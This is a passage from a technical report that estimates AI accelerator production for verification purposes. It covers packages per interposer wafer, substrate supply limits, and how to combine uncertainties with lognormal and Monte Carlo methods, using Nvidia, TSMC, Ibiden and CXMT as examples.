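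The count also changes in jumps. A wafer fits 16 squares with 54 mm sides, but only 14 with 55 mm sides. A 4% increase in interposer area can therefore reduce output by 12%, and a small error in an analyst's estimate of the size may change the count by two packages per wafer.

These counts assume that the packages form a regular grid, so that a saw can cut straight across the wafer. Staggered rows would fit about 32 H100s or 17 B200s, but would make cutting harder. A verifier who wants an upper limit should use the staggered figures.

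### Larger interposers

Chip makers measure interposers in reticles. One reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once, 26 × 33 mm, or 858 mm². TSMC's *2024 Annual Report* uses about 830 mm². To make a larger interposer, the machine exposes several adjoining areas and stitches the wiring together.

Interposers are quickly getting larger. TrendForce's *TSMC’s 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026) reports that a 5.5-reticle version is in volume production. TrendForce also reports that TSMC aims to mass-produce a 9.5-reticle version by 2027, with room for 12 or more memory stacks. TSMC (2026) plans a 14-reticle version for 2028, with about 10 large logic dies and 20 memory stacks.

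The table uses 830 mm² per reticle for the three largest sizes and assumes that they are square.

| Interposer | Area (mm²) | Wafer area ÷ interposer area | Packages that fit | Error from dividing areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, about 2 reticles | 1,700 | 41.6 | 28 | +49% |
| B200 and B300, about 3.3 reticles | 2,831 | 25.0 | 16 | +56% |
| 5.5 reticles | 4,565 | 15.5 | 9 | +72% |
| 9.5 reticles | 7,885 | 9.0 | 5 | +79% |
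| 14 reticles | 11,620 | 6.1 | 2 | +204% |

Shape affects the count more at the larger sizes. Only four 9.5-reticle interposers of 80 × 99 mm would fit on a wafer, and staggering the rows would make room for a third 14-reticle package.

A plant that moves from 3.3-reticle to 9.5-reticle interposers without adding capacity will make less than a third as many accelerators, but each one will be more powerful. The move from the H100 to the B200 had the same effect on a smaller scale. Epoch AI rates a B200 at about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so a wafer of B200s yields 43% fewer accelerators than a wafer of H100s but provides about 44% more computing power.

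That gain came from better chips as well as from packaging. An interposer wafer holds 28 logic dies when it carries H100s and 32 when it carries B200s. With packages the size of 14 reticles, it holds only 20, or 30 if the rows are staggered. Very large packages leave so much of the wafer's edge unused that the wafer may hold fewer logic dies.

A verifier also needs to know how many logic dies the designer puts in each package. TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026) reported that production plans for Nvidia's Rubin Ultra, due in 2027, remained focused on two dies per package, despite market rumours of four. With two dies per package instead of four, the same number of dies would make twice as many accelerators but provide no more total computing power.

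### From machines to wafers

Inspectors may find the machines on an interposer line without knowing how many wafers pass through them. For CoWoS-S, Patel and colleagues list lithography machines that print the pattern for the holes and wiring, etchers that cut it, plating machines that fill it with copper, and polishers that remove the excess metal. Flip-chip bonders then place the chips, and grinders thin the wafer. The line can process wafers only as fast as its slowest group of machines.

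Very little is public about how many wafers a month each machine on an interposer line can process. Public descriptions of CoWoS list the types of machine and some of their suppliers, but not their rates. A count of these machines therefore cannot yet be converted into wafers the way a bonder count can be converted into stacks.

Placement counts give a rough estimate of how many flip-chip bonders are needed. A wafer of B200s needs 160 placements, 10 for each package. At 500 dies an hour and 65% utilization, the central values for the memory bonders, one machine could fill about 1,500 wafers a month, and fewer than 50 could handle all of TSMC's capacity at the end of 2025. Large logic dies may take longer to place, so the number needed is probably higher. But a B300 needs 96 placements for its memory and only 10 on the interposer, so flip-chip bonders should be far less numerous than memory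 bonders and easier to hide.

The time a wafer needs for lithography and plating depends more on the number of wiring layers than on the size of the interposer, because the machines process the whole wafer for every layer. *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026) reports that Samsung expects HBM4E could need twice as many layers as HBM3E. If these machines were the bottleneck, the same line would finish about half as many wafers with twice the layers.

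Some equipment for packaging smartphone processors also works for CoWoS, including machines for deposition, plating, grinding and moulding. A count restricted to the declared CoWoS line would miss the capacity these machines could add.

The size of the building gives another rough limit. Patel and colleagues estimated that TSMC's packaging plant in Zhunan, which covers 14.3 hectares, had room for potentially 1 million wafers a year, or about seven per square metre. The figure includes two other packaging processes and assumes the plant is full of equipment, but Zhunan was far from full in 2023.

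### Checking the method against Nvidia's output in 2025

One way to test these packages-per-wafer figures is to calculate how many wafers Nvidia's sales would have required and compare the result with Epoch AI's estimate of 377,000 CoWoS wafers for 2025. The calculation below assumes 16 packages per wafer for Blackwell, 28 for the older Hopper generation (H100, H200 and H20), and a 95% packaging yield for both. It uses Epoch AI's figure of eight weeks between packaging and sale. Because the sales data stop on 26 October, it also assumes that sales continued at the October rate until the end of the year.

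| Accelerators packaged in 2025 | Number | Wafers |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell, sold by the end of 2025 | 2.69 million | 177,000 |
| Hopper, sold by the end of 2025 | 0.84 million | 31,000 |
| H20s that export controls blocked | 0.34 million | 13,000 |
| H200s in stock | 0.63 million | 24,000 |
| Blackwell, finished or in production | 1.3 million | 86,000 |
| Total | 5.8 million | 331,000 |

Sales account for only 208,000 wafers, a little over half of Epoch AI's estimate. Most of the rest is inventory. In April 2025 the United States restricted exports of the H20, a slower chip made for China, which left Nvidia with 600,000 to 700,000 it couldn't sell. Epoch AI estimates that about half of these went through packaging in 2025, as did nearly all of the 700,000 unsold H200s.

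The last row is the least certain. Nvidia reported $8.8 billion of finished goods and another $8.8 billion of work in process in January 2026. Epoch AI attributes 70 to 80% of the company's inventory to data-centre chips and assumes that about 70% of the unfinished chips had reached packaging. Subtracting the H200s leaves about $8.8 billion of Blackwell inventory. At Epoch AI's component prices, a Blackwell costs roughly $6,700 to make, so this inventory represents about 1.3 million Blackwells.

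The total is 12% below Epoch AI's, possibly because sales accelerated late in the year or because Blackwell's packaging yield was lower than 95%. In its analysis of the B200's cost, Epoch AI allows for a yield between 65% and 95%. A yield of 80% would raise the total to 380,000 wafers, almost exactly the published estimate.

The same calculation for 2024 gives about 187,000 wafers, which matches Epoch AI's estimate for that year. The match is partly luck, and neither comparison is independent, because Epoch AI uses the same sales data and a similar geometric method. JP Morgan's estimate of 192,000 wafers for 2024 is better evidence, although the bank does not publish its method.

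Epoch AI and JP Morgan also roughly agree on AMD, at 55,000 and 52,000 wafers for 2025. They differ more on Google, at 81,000 and 96,000. JP Morgan counts Google's chips under Broadcom, which helps design them, so its figure may include chips that Broadcom makes for other customers.

Another bank, UBS, forecasts that Nvidia will need 678,000 wafers in 2026, almost 40% more than in 2025, according to Zuhair's *NVIDIA’s CoWoS Demand Is Expected to See a Massive Yearly Rise*. That implies about 490,000 wafers for 2025, 30% above Epoch AI's estimate. If TSMC had supplied them all, only about 19,000 of its 645,000 wafers would have been left for Amazon and every other customer once Google and AMD had theirs. UBS may be including wafers from other companies. SemiMedia's *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026* (2025) reports that Morgan Stanley expects Nvidia to use 595,000 wafers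 in 2026, of which TSMC will process 510,000. On that forecast, a verifier who watched only TSMC would miss 14% of Nvidia's wafers.

UBS expects Nvidia's 678,000 wafers to yield more than 7.4 million accelerators, according to Huanqiu's *瑞银报告:英伟达 2026 年 CoWoS 晶圆需求同比涨 40% 台积电产能难满足*. That is about 11 per wafer. A wafer of Blackwells yields about 15 working accelerators, and a wafer of 5.5-reticle packages yields about 9, so the forecast would fit a mix of the two sizes.

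Product mix and inventory can both mislead a verifier who converts wafers into accelerators. At a 95% yield, 377,000 wafers could provide 5.7 million Blackwells or 10 million Hoppers. By the calculation above, 5.8 million accelerators went through packaging in 2025, but Nvidia sold only about 4.3 million. None of the difference was hidden, yet it is more than five times the largest test quantity of 260,000.

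### When the wafer stops being the right unit

A count of silicon interposers covers only some accelerators. TSMC offers silicon interposers up to about 2,700 mm² and recommends CoWoS-L or CoWoS-R for anything larger. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) confirmed through a teardown that the B200 uses CoWoS-L. The number of packages per wafer still depends on the same geometry, but verifiers have to count wafers of moulding compound instead. The silicon bridges inside them come from other wafers, and each of those can supply many packages.

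Intel's EMIB-T puts bridges inside the substrate, so it uses no interposer wafer. Ahmad and colleagues expect Google to use EMIB-T for a future accelerator. Intel has tested a 3 × 18 mm bridge, and roughly 1,200 bridges of that size would fit on a wafer. If each package needed nine, one for the logic dies and one for each of eight memory stacks, a wafer could supply about 130 packages. Verifiers who mistook a wafer of these bridges for a wafer of B200 interposers would underestimate output by a factor of eight.

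Rectangular panels waste less space at the edges than round wafers. ASE has made wiring layers on a 600 × 600 mm panel and cut it into four so that the pieces would fit existing assembly equipment. A 300 mm square holds 25 interposers of the B200's size, compared with 16 on a round wafer of the same width. A full panel of 510 × 515 mm, which other companies have demonstrated, would hold about 81. Counting each full panel of this size as one wafer would make the estimate too low by a factor of five. Ahmad and colleagues expect designs that avoid round wafers to reach commercial accelerators over the next several years.

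At the other extreme, TSMC plans a 40-reticle system for 2029 that would take up almost half the area of a wafer. Each wafer would have room for only one of these very powerful devices.

### Interposers for the 100 bonders

For the site with 100 bonders, 16 packages per wafer is a good central value, with a range of 14 to 17 if the verifier knows that the product resembles a Blackwell. That range is much narrower than the ranges for bonder speed, utilization or yield. If the product could be anything from an H100 to a 5.5-reticle design, the range widens to 9 to 28.

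At 95% packaging yield, producing the central estimate of 2.3 million accelerators a year would take about 150,000 interposer wafers a year, or roughly 12,500 a month. That is close to TSMC's entire CoWoS capacity at the end of 2023. A site with 100 bonders but only 5,000 interposer wafers a month could finish about 900,000 accelerators a year, however fast its bonders worked.

The middle test quantity of 26,000 Nvidia-type accelerators would need about 1,700 wafers, less than 0.3% of TSMC's supply in 2025.

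## Substrate supply as a separate upper limit

Every accelerator needs a substrate, including those without HBM that a count of memory bonders would miss. A plant therefore cannot finish more accelerators than its supply of substrates allows:

A ≤ (D + R) × yₛ

D is the number of suitable substrates delivered in a year, and R is the number the plant takes from stock. The assembly yield, yₛ, is the share of mounted substrates that end up in working accelerators. It is at least as high as the packaging yield, because a package that fails on the interposer never uses a substrate. A verifier who wants a strict upper limit can set yₛ to 100%.

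### How manufacturers build a substrate

A substrate has a stiff core containing woven glass cloth, with thin layers of film and copper on both sides. According to the Polymer Innovation Blog, these layers have no glass cloth because glass would make it harder for lasers to drill tiny holes through them.

The manufacturer presses a sheet of film, 10 to 100 micrometres thick, onto each side of the core and hardens it. A laser drills the holes, a plating line adds the copper wiring, and the process repeats for the next pair of layers. The wiring spreads out layer by layer, from the closely spaced bumps under the interposer to the much larger solder balls on the substrate's underside.

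A substrate for a PC processor has 6 layers of film and one for high-performance computing (HPC) has 18, according to Ajinomoto figures quoted in GII's *ABF(味之素增材膜)*. The HPC substrate also has 3.5 times the area, so it uses about ten times as much film. It has 20 layers of wiring, including the copper on both faces of the core.

The glass cloth limits how much the substrate expands when heated. *Ajinomoto Build-up Film*, a 2021 brochure from Ajinomoto Fine-Techno USA, lists expansion rates of 20 to 39 parts per million per °C for the films, compared with about 3 for silicon. Between 30 and 150 °C, a loose strip of film as long as a Blackwell interposer (54 mm) would grow by 0.13 to 0.25 mm, while the same length of silicon would grow by only 0.02 mm. This mismatch can warp the package and crack its joints, so manufacturers use a low-expansion cloth called T-glass to reduce it.

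### Which substrates are suitable

Accelerators use large substrates with many layers, but so do some other chips. The table shows what one Chinese manufacturer offers for each use.

| Use | Length of side | Wiring layers |
|---|---|---|
| PC processors | 20–70 mm | 6–16 |
| Network chips | 21–110 mm | 8–20 |
| AI accelerators and server processors | 35–120 mm | 8–26 |

Layer counts for particular accelerators are hard to find. An anonymous presentation, *Advanced Packaging & Substrates*, gives 20 to 24 layers for Blackwell and 28 to 32 or more for its successor, Vera Rubin. The presentation is a weak source, but its Blackwell figure is consistent with the 18 layers of film.

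For the site with 100 bonders, a suitable substrate would be at least 70 mm on each side and have about 20 layers. Its finest lines would be about 9 micrometres wide and 12 micrometres apart, which is the Chinese manufacturer's limit in mass production. These are commercial requirements, and a state that could not meet them might accept a slower or less reliable product.

### Supply in 2025 and 2026

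The Japanese company Ibiden is a key supplier of substrates for Nvidia's accelerators. It plans to increase its capacity, measured by area, by 150% between 2024 and 2027, according to SemiMedia. I-Connect007's *Ibiden Approves ¥500 Billion Electronics Investment* describes spending over the three fiscal years from 2026. The first new lines should start in fiscal 2027, according to a summary of the company's filing in Japan IR's *Notice Regarding Capital Investment for High-Performance IC Package Substrates* (2026).

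I-Connect007 reports that Taiwanese companies had 41.3% of the ABF substrate market in 2025. The three largest, Unimicron, Kinsus and Nan Ya PCB, are expanding again, according to *AMD opens EFB front beyond CoWoS, putting Taiwan substrate trio in play* (Wang, 2026). Other suppliers include Shinko and Toppan in Japan, Samsung Electro-Mechanics in South Korea and AT&S in Austria.

These companies are not interchangeable. DIGITIMES has reported that Unimicron's yields on advanced substrates were lower than Ibiden's. An investor newsletter, *ABF* by nikhs, quotes an analyst who considers Ibiden the only company able to mass-produce Nvidia's substrates at a good yield.

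Chinese companies are catching up. Shennan Circuits mass-produces substrates with up to 22 layers and is developing versions with 24 or more, according to SMM's *Shennan Circuits Reports Strong PCB, Packaging Substrate Business Growth & Project Progress* (2026). The Chinese manufacturer in the table says it mass-produces substrates with 26 layers. Judging by these figures, both could supply substrates for a Blackwell-type accelerator but not for Vera Rubin.

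Nearly all substrate makers depend on two Japanese suppliers. Ajinomoto makes more than 95% of the film for processor substrates, TrendForce reported in 2025. Nittobo makes about 90% of the world's T-glass, according to TrendForce's *2026 T-Glass Supply Shortages*, although t.media puts its share of T-glass for ABF substrates at roughly 70%.

T-glass has been scarce throughout 2026, and Nittobo expects no new capacity before mid-2027. In August the company planned to triple its capacity by March 2029, but its president said that "even this expansion will not be enough", according to TrendForce's *Nittobo Raises FY2027 Net Profit Forecast by JPY 3B*. By November it had raised its fiscal 2029 target to 3.6 times the fiscal 2025 level, Li (2026) reports in *Nittobo's T-Glass supply crunch deepens despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan*.

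Reports disagree about whether film is scarce too. In June, Ajinomoto said it could meet demand through 2030, according to Digital Today. Two months later, Song (2026), in *'Insulating Film' Emerges as a New Bottleneck for AI Chips*, reported that Ajinomoto's lines were almost full and that the company was prioritizing AI products. Quartr's *Ajinomoto (2802) Investor update summary* (2026) suggests an explanation. The company can raise output by moving from one shift to several, so lines that are full on one shift may still have a lot of spare capacity.

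### From panels to accelerators

Manufacturers make many substrates on one large panel and then cut it up. Song cites an estimate by Meritz Securities that a 515 × 515 mm panel yields 270 substrates of 830 mm² but only 20 of 10,000 mm². Dividing the panel's area by the substrate's would give 320 and 26, so the edges waste more space when the substrates are large, as they do on interposer wafers.

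A count of substrates is of little use for estimating supply without their size. In 2021 Shennan Circuits planned a factory to make more than 200 million flip-chip substrates a year, according to Yicai Global. That output would take about 740,000 panels a year at 270 substrates per panel, but about 5.6 million if each substrate were 80 mm square, with 36 to a panel.

Panel counts can be just as misleading. In 2025 the Chinese manufacturer in the table had a plant designed for 3.36 million panels a year, with enough equipment installed for 1.05 million. It processed 727,000 and sold 123,000. The gap between panels processed and sold is probably so large because the company measures output at the build-up stage, which a panel goes through once for every pair of film layers. An average of about six passes per panel, or 12 film layers, would account for the difference.

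Suppose a plant that can run 1.05 million passes a year supplies the 100-bonder site. If the substrates are 80 mm square, six rows of six fit on a panel and leave 35 mm in each direction for edges and cuts. With 18 film layers, each panel needs nine passes.

Yield is harder to estimate, because substrate makers rarely publish it. The newsletter *ABF* gives 90 to 95% for conventional substrates without citing a source. If flaws are scattered evenly through the film, a substrate with 10.5 times as much film as a PC substrate will have 10.5 times as many flaws on average. If 98% of PC substrates pass, the yield for accelerators would be 0.98¹⁰·⁵, or about 81%. The table uses 80% for the Blackwell-type substrate and calculates the yield of a larger one the same way.

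| Step | 80 mm square, 20 layers | 100 mm square, 28 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Build-up passes per year | 1,050,000 | 1,050,000 |
| Passes per panel | 9 | 13 |
| Panels per year | 117,000 | 81,000 |
| Substrates per panel | 36 | 20 |
| Substrate yield | 80% | 60% |
| Good substrates per year | 3.4 million | 0.97 million |
| Accelerators at 95% assembly yield | 3.2 million | 0.92 million |

The central estimate from the bonders was 2.3 million accelerators a year, so the supply of Blackwell-type substrates would not limit the site's output. If the site made an accelerator with the same memory but the larger substrate, it could finish only 0.92 million a year and would not need most of its bonders.

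With a yield of 60% to 95% and 30 to 36 substrates per panel, there would be enough of the smaller substrate for 2.0 to 3.8 million accelerators. A verifier looking for an upper limit should use 3.8 million, or 4.2 million assuming no failures.

### Whether the limit is independent

A substrate count shares few errors with a bonder count. The largest error in the bonder estimate, the assumed speed of the machines, does not affect the substrate count, because a different company makes the substrates with its own presses, laser drills and plating lines. If a state under-reported its bonders, the substrate suppliers would still have records of its purchases.

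However, some errors affect both the packaging and substrate estimates, which matters when a verifier combines the limits statistically. A verifier who assumes too small an accelerator will overestimate both the packages per interposer wafer and the substrates per panel. Assembly yield also overlaps with packaging yield. Analysts may also estimate substrate shipments from forecasts of Nvidia's sales, which would make the two figures agree even if both were wrong.

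Other products need substrates from the same production lines. *AI demand pushes global ABF substrate market into shortage* (Wang, 2026) reports rising demand for server processors as well as accelerators, and *Advanced Packaging* (Braun) notes that high-performance network processors also need large substrates with many layers. Each chip has its own pattern of contacts, so a plant could not simply mount an accelerator on a substrate made for a server processor, but the line that made that substrate could switch to making substrates for accelerators. A verifier should therefore subtract other uses from the limit only after confirming them.

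Substrates delivered in one year may also go into products made in another. Chen Shin-hui, an economist quoted by TVBS, said that long waits for memory and processors in 2025 had led customers to buy in advance, which raised demand for ABF substrates. A plant with stockpiled substrates could exceed the limit implied by one year's deliveries.

Designers can also change the substrate. Reducing it from 20 layers to 16 would cut the passes per panel from nine to seven, so the same line could make 29% more panels. The accelerator might have to run more slowly, because there would be less room for power and signal wiring. Embedding components in the substrate can lower output because, according to Counterpoint Research, a single defective component can ruin the whole package.

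### When the limit binds

The world's total substrate capacity is far too large to be a useful limit. Sales of ABF-type substrates came to about $7.8 billion in 2025, by one industry estimate. The Chinese manufacturer received an average of about $1,090 per panel, and at that price the world bought roughly 7 million panels. If those also averaged 12 film layers, the same build-up capacity could have made substrates for about 130 million Blackwell-type accelerators. The leading companies probably charge more per panel, so the true number of accelerators may be much lower. But even a quarter of 130 million would be more than five times Nvidia's expected output for 2026.

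The limit becomes useful when few plants can make a suitable substrate. A state that wanted 28-layer substrates and could not buy from Japan, Taiwan or South Korea might have no supplier. Building a new plant takes years, and nikhs estimates that qualifying one takes 30 to 36 months.

A general shortage of substrates does not necessarily mean a shortage for accelerators. Counterpoint expected supply to fall about 20% short of demand in 2026, but PC and phone makers are more likely to be affected than AI companies. TrendForce reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Amazon had booked most of Nittobo's premium cloth for the year. *AI chip demand revives co-investment deals as ABF substrate capacity fills* (Wang, 2026) reports that Nvidia, AMD and the large cloud companies have also reserved substrate capacity through 2028.

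The shortage has still affected companies that booked late. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) reports that delays in securing components have held back other large buyers, such as Google. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, has called substrates a critical bottleneck, according to Braun.

Supply has swung between shortage and surplus before. In 2021 Nan Ya expected demand to exceed supply until 2023 (Fortune, 2021), but by 2024 falling PC demand had left manufacturers with spare capacity. The cause of a shortage can also change. In September 2026, Wu (2026) described the bottleneck shifting from materials, the main shortage in the first half of the year, to equipment. A verifier would therefore need to recalculate the limit at least once a year.

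### Watching film and glass suppliers

A state could build a substrate plant in secret, but supplying that plant without buying from Ajinomoto or Nittobo would be harder. About 98.7% of the build-up film used in substrates comes from Japan, according to GII. Records from one company, or Japanese export records, could therefore reveal a customer that no inspector knew about. These records may become less useful, since GII also reports that other film makers are trying to qualify their products.

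Inspectors can also use film deliveries to check declared plants. Each build-up pass uses two sheets of film, or 0.53 square metres, so the plant in the example would need about 560,000 square metres a year. If the plant bought much more film than its declared production required, inspectors could ask to see the scrap or the remaining stock.

Comparing a plant's film and glass purchases can indicate what kind of substrates it makes, because the amount of film depends on the number of build-up layers, while the amount of glass depends mainly on the area and thickness of the core. A plant that bought three times as much film per square metre of glass as a maker of PC substrates would probably be making substrates for accelerators or servers. The comparison is approximate, because large substrates often have thicker cores and manufacturers also use T-glass in substrates for phones.

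Film totals alone would not reveal a small diversion. The middle test quantity of 26,000 Nvidia-type accelerators needs about 950 panels, which use about 4,500 square metres of film worth around $100,000. By the same rough figures used to estimate world capacity, that is 0.02% of the film sold in a year. Even the largest test quantity would need 0.2%, far less than the normal variation in scrap. A verifier would have to trace individual deliveries to find either diversion.

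## Combining the factors and computing the uncertainty band

The estimates so far changed one factor at a time and left the others at their central values. At a real site every factor could be wrong at once, and the width of the final band depends heavily on whether the errors cancel or reinforce one another.

### Why errors in a product add as logarithms

The basic equation multiplies its factors, so percentage errors don't simply add up. If the bonders run at half the assumed speed and for 20% fewer hours, output is 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the estimate. The shortfall is 60%, not 70%. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

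ln A = ln T + ln b + ln 8,760 + ln u + ln y₁ + ln y₂ − ln h − ln k

On the natural log scale, doubling and halving are equal errors in opposite directions, +0.69 and −0.69. This suits a factor like bonder speed, where the estimate could be double or half the true value.

Analysts often describe such a factor with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. If there is a 90% chance that the factor lies between L and H, its midpoint is √(L × H), and half the width of the range on the logarithmic scale is:

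w = ½ × ln(H / L)

Errors are independent if a mistake about one factor is no guide to mistakes about the others. Some will then be too high and others too low, and the half-widths combine as squares:

W = √(w₁² + w₂² + w₃² + …)

If all the errors have the same cause and always point the same way, nothing cancels and the half-widths add directly:

W = w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + …

In both cases, the 90% band runs from the midpoint divided by e^W to the midpoint multiplied by e^W. If two factors could each be off by 2x, the estimate could be off by 2.7x if their errors are independent and by 4x if they are fully shared.

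### The band for 100 bonders

The table uses the ranges from the sections on bonders, yield and working hours. It also allows for a 10% error in the number of tools, in case inspectors missed some machines or included some that do other work. The accelerator is a Blackwell-type design with eight 12-high stacks, so stack height and stacks per accelerator are known. The last column gives each factor's share of the variance, which is its w² divided by the total.

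| Factor | Low | Central | High | Half-width (w) | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds per hour | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 0.69 | 70% |
| Utilization | 40% | 65% | 85% | 0.38 | 21% |
| Stack yield | 60% | 80% | 90% | 0.20 | 6% |
| Packaging yield | 80% | 95% | 98% | 0.10 | 1.5% |
| Tools | 90 | 100 | 110 | 0.10 | 1.5% |

If the errors are independent, W is 0.83 and the estimate could be off by a factor of 2.3 either way. The midpoint is 1.7 million accelerators a year and the band runs from 0.75 million to 3.9 million.

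Setting every factor to its low value gives 0.4 million accelerators, and setting every factor to its high value gives 7.5 million, 19 times as many. Both extremes are very unlikely if the errors are independent. Each factor has a 5% chance of falling below its range, so the chance that all five do is about one in three million.

Uncertainty about bonder speed widens the band far more than any other input. If inspectors counted the tools perfectly, the estimate's possible error would fall only from a factor of 2.29 to 2.27. If they instead measured bonder speed to within 10%, it would fall to 1.6.

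A rough tool count widens the uncertainty band only a little. The sales target of SEMES, Samsung's equipment subsidiary, implied 80 to 150 bonders in 2024, and TrendForce's *Rising HBM Production by Samsung and SK Hynix Energizes Korea’s TC Bonder* (2024) reported nearly 100 deliveries over the year to June. If a verifier knew the tool count only to within that range of 80 to 150, the band would be ×/÷2.4.

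The speed range is also the most debatable. Using the 500 to 1,000 dies an hour that SemiAnalysis gives for TC bonding in general would raise the midpoint to 2.4 million and narrow the band to ×/÷1.8. That band would probably be too narrow, because the industry's average output in 2025 was lower.

If the product were unknown and could be anything from an Ascend 910B (32 die placements) to a Blackwell (96), the band would widen to ×/÷2.7, from 1.1 million to 8.0 million accelerators. The number of placements would then account for 31% of the variance, second only to bonder speed.

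### Monte Carlo sampling

The lognormal formula gives a midpoint of 1.7 million, which is lower than the 2.3 million calculated from the central values. Utilization and yield cannot exceed 100%, so their ranges extend further below their central values than above them. The formula does not account for this asymmetry, so it puts the midpoint of utilization, for example, at 58% instead of 65%.

A Monte Carlo simulation can handle lopsided ranges. It picks a random value for each factor, calculates the output, and repeats this thousands of times. Removing the lowest 5% and highest 5% of the results leaves a 90% band.

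If each factor is equally likely to be above or below its central value and has a 5% chance of falling beyond each end of its range, the median is about 2.0 million accelerators a year, with a band of 0.9 million to 4.5 million. The median is still below 2.3 million because the factors can fall further below their central values than they can rise above them. These figures are better than the formula's for the whole site, but the formula is still convenient for comparing factors.

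Epoch AI uses this method to estimate how much of the world's packaging and memory supply went to each chip designer. It gives each uncertain input a triangular distribution, which peaks at the most likely value and falls in a straight line to zero on both sides. It then samples each input independently. Epoch AI reports using 10,000 draws for the estimates in its component explorer.

More draws make the simulation's result more stable, but they don't improve the input ranges. ChinaTalk used 200,000 draws to estimate how many accelerators smugglers brought into China in 2025. One report of a plot to sell China $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips then raised the median by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents.

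### Using the industry's average output

The calculation can also start from the industry's average output in 2025, about 180 sold dies per bonder per calendar hour, with a range of 100 to 300. This average, r, replaces bonds per hour, utilization and stack yield:

A = (T × r × 8,760 × y₂) / (h × k)

For the 100-bonder site, the median is about 1.5 million accelerators a year and the band is 0.8 million to 2.6 million. This band is narrower than the first because one measured quantity replaces three uncertain ones.

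The band is a little too narrow because r is an average over SK hynix, Samsung and Micron, and output per bonder at a single site could be higher or lower. If a site is typically within a factor of 1.5 of the average, the band widens to between 0.7 million and 3.0 million. The factor of 1.5 is an assumption, because memory makers don't publish output for individual sites.

The number of bonders in use worldwide is the least certain input to r. A verifier could therefore narrow the estimate for every site by obtaining complete delivery records from the few companies that make bonders.

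This second band is probably the better one for an ordinary commercial plant, while the first is safer for a secret one.

### Errors that move together

Independence is an unrealistic assumption for a new production line, where bonders may run slowly while engineers adjust them, stop often, and produce many faulty stacks. Suppose such a line places 400 dies an hour at 45% utilization, with a stack yield of 60% and a packaging yield of 85%. Each value is within its range, but together they mean the site would make 0.84 million accelerators a year, 63% below the figure for the central values.

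The correlation coefficient ρ measures how closely two errors move together, from −1 for exactly opposite errors to +1 for fully shared ones. For two factors, the formula becomes:

W² = w₁² + w₂² + 2ρw₁w₂

The next table applies this to the site's five factors.

| Assumption | Estimate could be off by a factor of |
|---|---|
| Faster bonding lowers stack yield (ρ = −0.5) | 2.1 |
| All errors independent | 2.3 |
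| Speed, utilization and both yields rise and fall together (ρ = 0.5) | 3.1 |
| All errors fully shared | 4.4 |

The correlations of 0.5 are illustrative because no public data exist to calculate them from. The positive correlation is more plausible when the verifier doesn't know whether a line is new or mature. A factor of 3.1 around a median of 2.0 million gives a band of roughly 0.6 million to 6.2 million. If inspectors know how long the line has been running, they can use separate ranges for new and mature lines and avoid much of this widening.

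The negative correlation applies when a line's operator can choose between speed and care. Export controls could push a plant toward the same trade-off. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that restrictions on Hanmi's advanced bonders matter little to CXMT, because it can run older machines more slowly without adding much to its costs.

Stack yield also depends on stack height. In *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) estimate that 70% of CXMT's 8-high HBM3 stacks survive stacking, and expect a lower figure for 12-high stacks. If the success rate per bond stayed the same, 59% of 12-high stacks would survive, and the same bonders would make 44% fewer good stacks than at 8-high. An analyst who changed the height but not the yield would expect a fall of only 33%.

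Correlation matters even more when a verifier adds up several sites. If ten equal sites each had an independent error of ×/÷2.3, their total would be accurate to within about 28%. But if the main error is in the assumed speed of a bonder model that all ten sites use, the total is proportionally as uncertain as the estimate for any one site.

ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total computing power shows how much the assumed correlation between errors can affect the range. The estimate adds legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic chips and remote access to foreign data centres. Its stated 90% range, 1.8 million to 4.8 million H100-equivalents, runs from the sum of the four low ends to the sum of the four high ends. That would be correct if the four errors were perfectly correlated. If they were independent, the range would be about 2.2 million to 4.0 million.

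### The smallest limit sets the output

A site's output cannot exceed the smallest of its limits from memory, interposers and substrates:

A ≤ min(A_memory, A_interposer, A_substrate)

A further limit can only lower this ceiling or leave it unchanged. Averaging the limits would be a mistake, because a site with enough memory for 3 million accelerators but enough interposers for only 1 million can make 1 million, not the average of 2 million.

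Suppose the 100-bonder site can process 10,000 interposer wafers a month, with a 10% error. At about 16 packages per wafer, interposers would limit the site to a median of 1.7 million accelerators a year, with a band of 1.4 million to 2.1 million. The substrate plant described earlier could supply enough substrates for 2.0 million to 3.8 million, so it would rarely be the bottleneck.

| Limits used | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
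|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 0.9 million | 2.0 million | 4.5 million |
| Interposers only | 1.4 million | 1.7 million | 2.1 million |
| The smaller of the two | 0.9 million | 1.6 million | 2.0 million |

The interposer count lowers the top of the band by more than half but doesn't raise the bottom, because the bonders might still be slow. The combined median is slightly below both separate medians because memory is the smaller limit in about 40% of cases and interposers in the rest. Taking the smaller of the two medians would therefore overestimate output a little.

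The rule works only if each count is complete. If the state has an undeclared second interposer line, output could exceed 2.0 million. The counts must also include components from stock and any that the site buys from elsewhere.

The production limits set by different components can be far apart, as they are for Huawei. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that China's advanced logic capacity could supply dies for more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026. But they expected CXMT to make only about 2 million HBM stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Counting only logic wafers would have overestimated the number of accelerators with domestic memory by a factor of almost 20.

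A count of bonders could mislead in the same way if good DRAM dies were scarce. Making 2 million good 8-high stacks at a 70% stack yield takes about 23 million die placements. Eight machines could do that in a year at the central speed and utilization for the 100-bonder site, or 26 machines at the low values. If China had 100 bonders stacking HBM, the memory limit from the bonder equation would therefore be several times what its supply of dies allowed. For a country with an immature memory industry, a verifier should also treat the supply of good DRAM dies as a limit.

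### From CXMT's wafers to memory stacks

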